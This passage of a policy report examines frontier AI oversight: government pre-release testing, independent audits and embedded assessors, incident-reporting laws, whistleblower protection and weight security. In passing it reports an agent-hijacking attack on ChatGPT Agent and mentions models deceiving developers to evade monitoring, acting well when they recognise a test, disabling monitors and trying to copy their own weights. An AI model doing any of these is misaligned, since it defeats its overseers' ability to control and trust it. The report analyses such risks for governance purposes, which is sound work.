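| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary on paper | Voluntary | Law, backed by fines |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release | Mostly after release |
| Main subject | National security risks | Cyber capabilities | Severe risks and safeguards | Compliance and systemic risks |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None in the order | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

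Only the EU has the legal right to test models and the legal power to act on the results, but it can generally use these powers only at a late stage. The US government sees models early but has no published rule for what happens next.

### What government testers can find

The best argument for access is that governments know things that companies don't. A company's biologists can test whether a model repeats textbook knowledge about pathogens, but they generally can't compare its answers with classified weapons research. An intelligence agency may also know which software flaws hostile states are already exploiting. The classified benchmark in the June order is meant to draw on this kind of knowledge. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023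 order provided, because any mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

There is less published evidence that this knowledge has led to discoveries. NIST reports how many evaluations CAISI has done but not what they found. In the Fable 5 case, the technique that alarmed the government came from Amazon's researchers, not the official testers.

The clearest public example comes from September 2025, when OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company also credited the UK institute with more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in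 its safeguards against biological misuse.

This is good evidence that government testers can find problems that a capable developer has missed. It is weaker evidence for a duty to give access before release, because CAISI did much of this work on a product that was already public. It also can't be used to estimate how often such discoveries happen, since a company chooses which ones to write about. A minimum standard could help by requiring institutes to publish each year how many serious problems they found and how many of those the developer already knew about.

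### Leaks, delay and favouritism

Each additional tester could leak a model or be hacked. To limit these risks, the June order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider-risk protections. The danger is greatest when the government holds the weights of a model that has no safeguards, but this is also when its tests can reveal the most.

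Delaying a release can harm safety as well as business, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. OpenAI objected to the GPT-5.6 process partly because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. If a company released a new model every two months, a 30-day review would take up half the time between releases. Officials could shorten the wait by starting tests on an unfinished version, but they would have to repeat some of them on the final one.

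Favouritism is harder to guard against because those harmed may never learn of it. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly approve one political party as a "trusted partner" and not the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor launch. There is no public proof that this has happened. But the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security notes that nobody explained why the June directive applied only to Anthropic's models. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was fair or vindictive.

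A poorly prepared government could make bad decisions even without bad motives. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an opaque, "almost vibes-based system".

Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. ARI has proposed a statute under which senior officials could halt or recall a model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court could uphold it only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the directive of 12 June would have expired on 15 June unless the government had gone to court.

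ARI's proposal would deal with much of the favouritism problem in the United States, but it would do less for users in other countries, who might have no standing in an American court.

### Which government tests a foreign model

Most countries have no frontier developer, so a duty to give access only to a developer's home government would do little for them. They would have to trust the US or Chinese government. If every participating government could instead test each model before it was sold in its territory, 20 governments taking 30 days each, one after another, would delay a launch by 600 days. Testing at the same time would cut the delay to 30 days, but 20 governments would then have access to an unreleased model, and many of them would lack the staff to test it properly.

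The June directive made the American option less attractive to allies. Kerry reports that diplomats were already frustrated that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos, at first admitted only US participants. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government's willingness to withdraw the best models from all foreign use had undermined its export programme. An ally that relies on American testing has to consider that the US government may use the results as a reason to cut off its access to the models.

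Having one competent institute test the model and share its conclusions with the others would be less wasteful. Some of the means to do this already exist. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Late that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Kerry wants the United States to use the network to review leading-edge models rather than surprise its allies.

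The network would first have to decide what its members may tell each other. An institute that used classified questions could share its verdict but might have to withhold its evidence, which would leave Kenya, for example, with little basis for checking an American conclusion. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign networks and may prefer not to warn their owners about a flaw that a model has found. It is also unclear whether the unpublished US framework lets developers share models with foreign governments, a question raised in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Read literally, the June directive would have barred the UK institute's foreign staff from a model they had just helped to test.

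Sharing would probably work best as a limited form of mutual recognition. A second institute would accept the first one's results on subjects that concern both, such as biological weapons, and run only the tests specific to its own country. Those might cover attacks on the country's electricity grid, or whether safeguards still work in its languages. The institutes would need common test methods, but not a common secret database.

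### Open-weight models and rival states

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about export controls, which can still work only at certain chokepoints. Testers would also need to assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards.

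Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US framework lets companies submit closed models for review and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. The voluntary review therefore misses many of the models that no government could withdraw after release, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek US approval.

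Developers are extremely unlikely to give a rival state's government direct access to their unreleased models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, will not give the NSA an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and Anthropic will not give one to a Chinese ministry. China has its own filing procedure before public release, so each state could at least commit to testing its own developers' models and telling the other which risks it had tested for and whether each model had passed. Either state could cheat by passing a dangerous model from a favoured company. The other could download an open-weight model after release and repeat the tests, but it could test a closed model only through the developer's interface, with the safeguards on. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones mostly closed, so the United States could check China's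 results more easily than China could check American results.

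## Independent evaluation and audit

Independent evaluation here means testing or audit by a body that is neither the developer nor a government agency. A developer that would never give a foreign government access to its unreleased model may still give a private evaluator access, and countries without their own testing institutes could read the evaluator's findings. Legislators in California and New York included independent evaluation in their frontier AI bills but later removed it. Since late September 2026, several of the leading American companies have promised to accept it voluntarily.

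### Testing, auditing and working inside the company

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every model for biological risk before release, with the safeguards switched off. An outside tester gets access to one model, asks it hard questions about pathogens, and reports how much it would help someone build a weapon. Even an excellent report may reveal nothing about whether the developer tests its other models as promised.

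An auditor asks the developer for records to check whether it followed its own framework. The auditor might find that the developer tested a version of the model that still refused dangerous questions, or ran the tests a week after launch. Auditing requires less knowledge of biology than testing does, but a developer with a weak framework can easily pass.

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, with much the same access as its staff. The assessor might learn from internal messages that engineers have been using an untested model in-house for a month, something nobody would have thought to tell a tester or an auditor. But assessors who rely on the company for desks, laptops and daily cooperation may find it harder to write something damaging about it.

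A single assignment often combines these jobs. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models, unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. A law that required only "independent evaluation" would let the developer choose whichever job was cheapest or least likely to embarrass it.

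### A duty that keeps dropping out of bills

Outside evaluation is one of the few subjects on which CSIS found no clear agreement among the nine texts it compared. In June 2025, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom proposed outside evaluations of developers. California's legislators added a requirement for them to SB 53 the next month but removed it from the final text. The same requirement was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, so a developer that uses none can comply by saying so.

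Illinois kept the duty in SB 315, making it the only one of the three American statutes to require outside audits. The act places obligations on the auditors as well as the developers. The annual audits begin in 2028, so nobody will know for more than a year whether the auditors find anything. A pending Michigan bill contains a similar duty, but CSIS warns that legislators may soften or remove it, as California's did. The Massachusetts bill would require only disclosure.

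The EU AI Act lets a company evaluate its own models. The EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to an existing one that is considered safe enough or the company cannot find adequate experts.

Industry objected that this clause went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The legal objection is fair, but signing the Code is voluntary.

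The exception for similar models makes sense when a company releases, say, a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have tested. A minimum standard that copied it should require the new model to be compared with one that outsiders tested. Otherwise, a company could make ten releases, each similar to the one before, and end up with a model very different from any that outsiders had tested.

The exception for companies that cannot find experts is harder to judge. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so a company may search in good faith and still not find one in time. But because the company runs the search itself, a regulator would want proof of a serious effort before accepting that none could be found.

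### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of six companies met at the White House and signed a short voluntary text titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's term for AI). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

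*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments as layers of controls and audits. The commitments had no dates at first. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Commitment | Date agreed in December |
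|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
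| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk signed as founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The White House's December statement therefore lists SpaceX instead of xAI.

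Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the EU Code, which requires outside evaluation, so their absence from the accord doesn't show that they reject it. The accord also extends a much weaker form of this duty to Meta, which declined to sign the EU Code.

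Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the text a positive step in many ways. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law over time. Until then, the promise of an audit could still bind a company in California if it wrote the promise into its safety framework.

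The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor who starts on 31 December might have nothing to audit against until the end of January. The standards are also internal, so six auditors could apply six different sets. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards together, and a planned industry standards authority (covered in the section on technical standards) might eventually supply a common set.

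The auditor's task is unclear too. In September, the companies wanted an auditor to assess whether their controls worked. Under the December statement, quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), they will hire one "to monitor model safety". Checking controls is ordinary audit work, but monitoring a model's safety sounds more like a job for a tester or an embedded assessor. The statement may just be loosely worded, but the companies have until the end of the month to decide whom to hire.

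### Who qualifies as an auditor

The accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires, or how to handle a conflict of interest. Desai (2026) makes this criticism in most detail in *Schellman CEO*. She points out that a firm might have helped design the controls it now reviews, or might accept a scope too narrow to cover the major risks. A customer could then mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

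Stan notes that no rule sets when the auditors must finish or the minimum they must examine. A signatory could therefore meet its deadline by hiring a consultancy on 30 December, asking it to examine only the filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons, and setting no date for the report.

Desai has a commercial interest here because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules on auditors, and its author is in the same business. Careful auditors would gain from rules that stopped sloppier rivals from undercutting them.

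Anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing, so Desai's interest does not make the criticism wrong. Her interest matters more when assessing the remedy. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. If a government made accreditation compulsory, the requirement could favour firms like hers over nonprofits that know far more about AI models.

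Assurance firms and technical evaluators have different skills, as Desai accepts. An assurance firm knows how to sample records and trace who approved what, but it may not notice that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. An experienced technical evaluator would look for that, but may be much worse at working out whether a board committee received a report. A full examination of a frontier developer probably needs both, and qualified people are scarce.

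Trump raised a more basic doubt when he told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. That is a fair objection when evaluators have only two weeks and a login, but a weaker one when they have months and can question the engineers, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow.

### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a six-member team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can decline to have the team back.

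METR will publish its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out a test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

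OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four organisations.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
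| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Employee-level access seems broader than access limited to an agreed scope, although a generous scope could allow nearly as much. The right to request a delay matters most just before a launch, because a finding that appears a month after a model goes on sale can no longer influence the decision to release it.

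METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much readers can lose when a report is redacted. It examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

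Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, a broader right than the "narrow" redactions in the October announcement, though the work began in August and may have had separate terms. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, arguably for safety as well as commercial reasons.

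But METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider therefore cannot check whether METR chose the right one. The report is still useful because METR had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

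METR has less of a financial conflict of interest in this case than a commercial auditor would, since a firm that sells audits has to worry about whether the client will hire it again. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR can afford to refuse a fee, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

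METR still depends on both companies for access, and either could decline to renew a voluntary arrangement after a harsh report. Working with both lets the same people compare two developers, which few outsiders have been able to do, but it also means that a blind spot at METR would affect what the public learns about both.

Concentration also makes leaks more damaging. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation with inside knowledge of two leading laboratories will attract more capable attackers, and developers can fairly ask an evaluator to meet strict security requirements before giving it access.

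### What a minimum clause would have to say

The independence clause could start from Anthropic's own test and bar evaluators that hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially. It should also bar firms from reviewing controls they helped design and require them to disclose their other business with the developer. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether an evaluator qualifies. A regulator could keep a list of approved evaluators, open to technical nonprofits as well as accredited firms, and require developers to get its consent before dismissing one partway through the work.

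The clause on access would have to specify whether the evaluator is running a test or an audit. A test requires a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to use it, while an audit requires the unredacted framework, the test records and interviews with staff. The clause should also require tests to finish before release and audits to finish at a fixed point each year. The Paris Declaration's "where appropriate" would not be enough, because the developer would decide what was appropriate. Requiring every developer to have an embedded team is probably too much for now, because few people could staff one.

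The evaluator should write and publish its own conclusions. The developer could remove only information in listed categories, such as weapons details and trade secrets, and could delay the report only for a fixed period. The evaluator would have the right, which METR obtained, to state that redactions occurred and whether its findings depend on them. A regulator would receive the full version. Under this rule, an official could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from the November report and judged whether METR interpreted it soundly.

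As with government tests, participating countries could accept one another's approved evaluators, which would spare developers repeated audits of the same framework. Each government would then rely on the others not to approve auditors that are weak or controlled by the developers they audit.

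## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Testers usually examine a model before its release, and auditors come once a year. A duty to report incidents covers problems that arise at other times, but it works only if the developer notices the problem, decides that it qualifies and reports it. The Seoul commitments contain no duty to report incidents, and a pending Michigan bill would let each developer decide whether and how to report, as CSIS notes.

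### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), four kinds of event qualify:

1. someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
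4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The catastrophe threshold is the same as for safety frameworks, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count.

Summaries of SB 53 tend to omit the injury condition. GCSP, for example, describes the law as requiring reports of stolen model weights, but it requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The deception clause is the only one that applies before anyone has been hurt.

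An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act defined incidents more broadly than California does. It covered theft, accidental release or escape of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The 2026 rewrite replaced this with California's definition.

The EU's term, "serious incident", covers much more. Under the safety chapter of the EU Code, published by the European Commission, signatories report deaths, serious harm to physical or mental health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches. They also report infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A signatory would have to tell the AI Office if a chatbot's advice contributed to one user's death, whereas the three American acts would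 require a report only if the developer had lost control of the model.

The EU definition is less clear about borderline cases. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The Code treats theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, but its glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that wanted to hide a theft could argue that it had nothing to report until the theft caused harm. That argument would be risky to make to a regulator, but a minimum standard could rule it out in one sentence.

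### Deadlines

Until 1 January 2027, only California's duty and the EU's are in force.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A finding, or reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Awareness of the model's involvement |
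| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient of a normal report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
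| First anonymised summary for legislators | From 2027 | From 2028 | By 2029 | None in the Code |

CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the act published by the Illinois General Assembly sets 72 hours.

The EU Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is probably longer for a death than for a breach because it takes longer to work out whether a model contributed to a death, although signatories must also report a link that they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood".

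When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as its length. If a developer in California investigates for six weeks before concluding that its model deceived it, the developer can argue that the 15-day period starts only after those six weeks. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a long internal investigation would not postpone the deadline.

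A single paragraph could satisfy the American reporting requirements. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from in-house use. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office make rules about the information provided after an incident, so New York could eventually ask for something closer to a European report.

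### Stolen weights, discovered on a Monday

Suppose a company discovers on Monday 11 January 2027 that an intruder copied the weights of its newest model over the weekend. The company is a large frontier developer under all three state acts and has signed the EU Code. As far as anyone knows, the intruder has not used the model and no one has been harmed.

The company must send the AI Office an initial report by Saturday 16 January. The report covers the dates of the theft, any harm so far, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. It must also record what the company does not yet know. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. An incident can count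 as resolved while the thief still has the weights, if the company has done what it can about the harm and has assessed and reduced the related risks.

Article 55 of the AI Act would still require a developer that had not signed the Code to report serious incidents, but not within a fixed number of days.

In California, New York and Illinois, the company does not have to report the theft, because no one has died or been injured. The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft becomes one only after it has injured or killed someone. Read literally, the rule would not apply even if the company learned that the thief was about to attack a hospital. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but these acts would not require them to.

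The original RAISE Act had a 72-hour deadline and a wider definition of a reportable incident, so New York would probably have learned of the theft within days. Under current law, the states might be told if a model deceived its developer to smuggle out its own weights, because the deception clause doesn't require an injury, but they would not be told if a spy stole the same weights.

If someone used the stolen model in March for a cyberattack that injured a patient, the theft would become reportable in all three states. The company would first have to find out that the attackers had used its model, which would be difficult because the thief would be running it on other computers and the company would have no logs.

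The AI Office would keep the report confidential, and the Code does not require it to warn anyone. Other developers with the same security flaw and the company's own government might never hear of the theft. Securities law could force a listed company to disclose it, but those rules exist to protect investors. The public would probably learn of it only from the company, a journalist or an employee.

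### What a common system would need

Governments would first have to agree on which categories of incident to report. GCSP's article proposes theft of weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. This list covers theft even if it has not hurt anyone, which closes the gap in the American acts. "Behaviour outside intended limits" would need a narrower definition, because chatbots do things every day that their developers did not intend. The article also suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours.

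The OECD already has a common reporting framework, published in 2025, with 29 criteria for describing incidents so that governments can compare reports from different countries and industries. The framework is voluntary. The OECD also runs an incident monitor, but it relies on news coverage, so it misses incidents that companies keep private.

There is little evidence so far that governments use the framework. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) sought to align the AI Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's work "wherever possible". That guidance does not cover the separate reporting duty for frontier models, and none of the three American acts adopts the framework.

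A severity scale would help a regulator decide which reports need attention first. Nuclear regulators rate events from 0 to 7, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. On a similar scale for AI, the theft of model weights might score high even before anyone was harmed, because the developer can't get them back. A jailbreak fixed within an hour would score low. The score could also determine the reporting deadline and how widely the regulator shares the report.

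Near misses are harder to cover. The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories need to report patterns of near misses only when these seem connected to an actual serious incident. A company whose model tried and failed to copy its weights 40 times might have nothing to report in Europe, though it might have to report the attempts in California if they involved deception. Reporting every such event within 72 hours would overwhelm a small office. A quarterly count by category, with details of the worst few, would be more manageable.

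A standard also needs a body to receive the reports and pass on what others need to know. California may send a report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. New York's looser wording allows it to share reports with "other governmental entities". If a developer complies with New York's law by meeting an approved federal reporting rule, it must send the state a copy of each report at the same time. An international standard could borrow this approach. Participating countries could agree on one form, which the developer would send to its home regulator and copy to the others.

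### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for incidents, a small step towards sharing information. The Chinese government confirmed it the next day. The two governments' texts match closely, except that the White House refers to "SI" (super intelligence) incidents and China to "AI incidents". The governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

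The passages quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident, name the office in each country that would respond, or set a response time. Neither government is known to have used the channel between them since.

A channel like this does a different job from a reporting system. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and disrupted a Chinese power grid, the US government would urgently want to explain that it had not ordered an attack. It would have much less reason to tell China that someone had stolen an American model's weights, especially if it suspected Chinese spies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that the two capitals need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. That seems right, because officials who have never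 spoken will find it hard to judge whether an explanation is true. (The Paris Declaration, which neither country signed, also supports rapid alert systems.)

### What aviation reporting relies on

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to a programme that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. It has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

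This system works under conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. Many thousands of people can file reports, so removing the name from a report hides who wrote it. Airlines also fly the same few types of aircraft, so a fault that one crew reports is likely to matter to others. Only about a dozen companies build frontier models, so an anonymous report that "a developer's coding agent disabled its monitor" might be easy to trace. A regulator could combine several reports before publishing, as the state acts require for their summaries, but there may be too few incidents for this to help much.

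National practice contributed a lot to reporting standards in aviation and nuclear power, but countries that wanted reports from one another also wrote the duty into law. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in 1986, months after Chernobyl, and the international rules on investigating air accidents are based on a treaty from 1944. GCSP's suggestion that the two industries adopted reporting standards without waiting for treaties is therefore only partly right.

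### Liability, secrets and rivals

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. The EU Code recognises that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions. Doubts remain about whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, a victim's lawyer would find the root cause analysis very useful. The law could bar the report as evidence while still allowing the underlying facts to be proved in other ways. American law already does something similar with federal air accident investigators' reports in civil damages suits.

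Trade secrets are a weaker objection, at least in the United States. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws. California and Illinois also tell officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing a report on, and a one-paragraph statement need not contain many secrets. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the final report must describe the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and explain how the safeguards failed.

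That description would also be valuable to an attacker. A regulator that held details of unfixed flaws from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. A common standard could reduce this risk by asking for a brief alert first and the technical details only after the flaw is fixed, unless other developers need them sooner to protect themselves. A rival that learned of the flaw might gain a marketing advantage, but it might also fix the same flaw in its own model.

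These worries give a company good reasons to decide that a borderline event was not an incident, and the threat of a fine will deter it only if it expects someone to discover the unreported event.

### Whistleblowers as a check

If a company chooses not to report an event, outsiders may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

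Large developers in California must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company has to update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee accused. If a dismissed employee sues, they must first show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a strong protection, because employers can usually find another reason to fire someone.

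But the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a sales manager or outside contractor who learns of a danger probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but a dangerous event may not break any law.

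In the case of the stolen weights, a security engineer could not accuse the company of failing to report the theft to California, because the company had no duty to report it. The engineer could instead report that the company had broken the security promises in its safety framework, which would violate SB 53, or that the theft had created a danger of catastrophe. Both routes seem open, but an engineer deciding whether to risk a career would want more certainty.

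Illinois copied most of these protections, including the internal channel, but left out California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees. CSIS calls the removal of whistleblower protections from New York's RAISE Act a missed opportunity, because such protections cost little and can give early warning of danger. Employees in New York may be able to use the state's general labour law, but the act gives them no dedicated channel. The Seoul commitments don't mention whistleblowers either, so they don't commit the Asian and Gulf companies that signed them to any whistleblower protections.

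The EU relies mainly on its 2019 whistleblowing directive, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects a wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors and job applicants, and in some circumstances protects people who go public. The EU Code adds little. It lists a no-retaliation rule and yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy as examples of a "healthy risk culture". The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the existing protections were too limited. They wanted a dedicated channel at the AI Office that would accept anonymous reports and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets. The office has since opened a whistleblower tool.

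Whistleblower protection is weaker across borders. In the Monday example, the company must report the theft to only one of the four regulators, the AI Office. If it failed to, an engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office could not count on SB 53 for protection, because the act covers disclosures to California's attorney general and federal authorities but not to foreign regulators. A minimum standard could require each country to protect employees and contractors who report to any participating regulator. Governments would probably insist on exceptions for classified information, and the United States seems very unlikely to protect an engineer who took a laboratory's secrets to a Chinese ministry.

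## Security of model weights

A developer can test a model carefully, accept every audit and still lose control of it if someone copies the weights. The thief can train away the model's refusals and run it on other computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or switch it off. None of the duties discussed so far would bind the thief, who has no safety framework to follow and will not report accidents. (The section on incident reporting covers the developer's own duty to report a theft.)

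Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running GPT-4 or a similar model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief could have generated a million words for under $7. A small-time criminal might struggle to find enough hardware to run a frontier model, which takes up terabytes, but a state or a well-funded gang would not.

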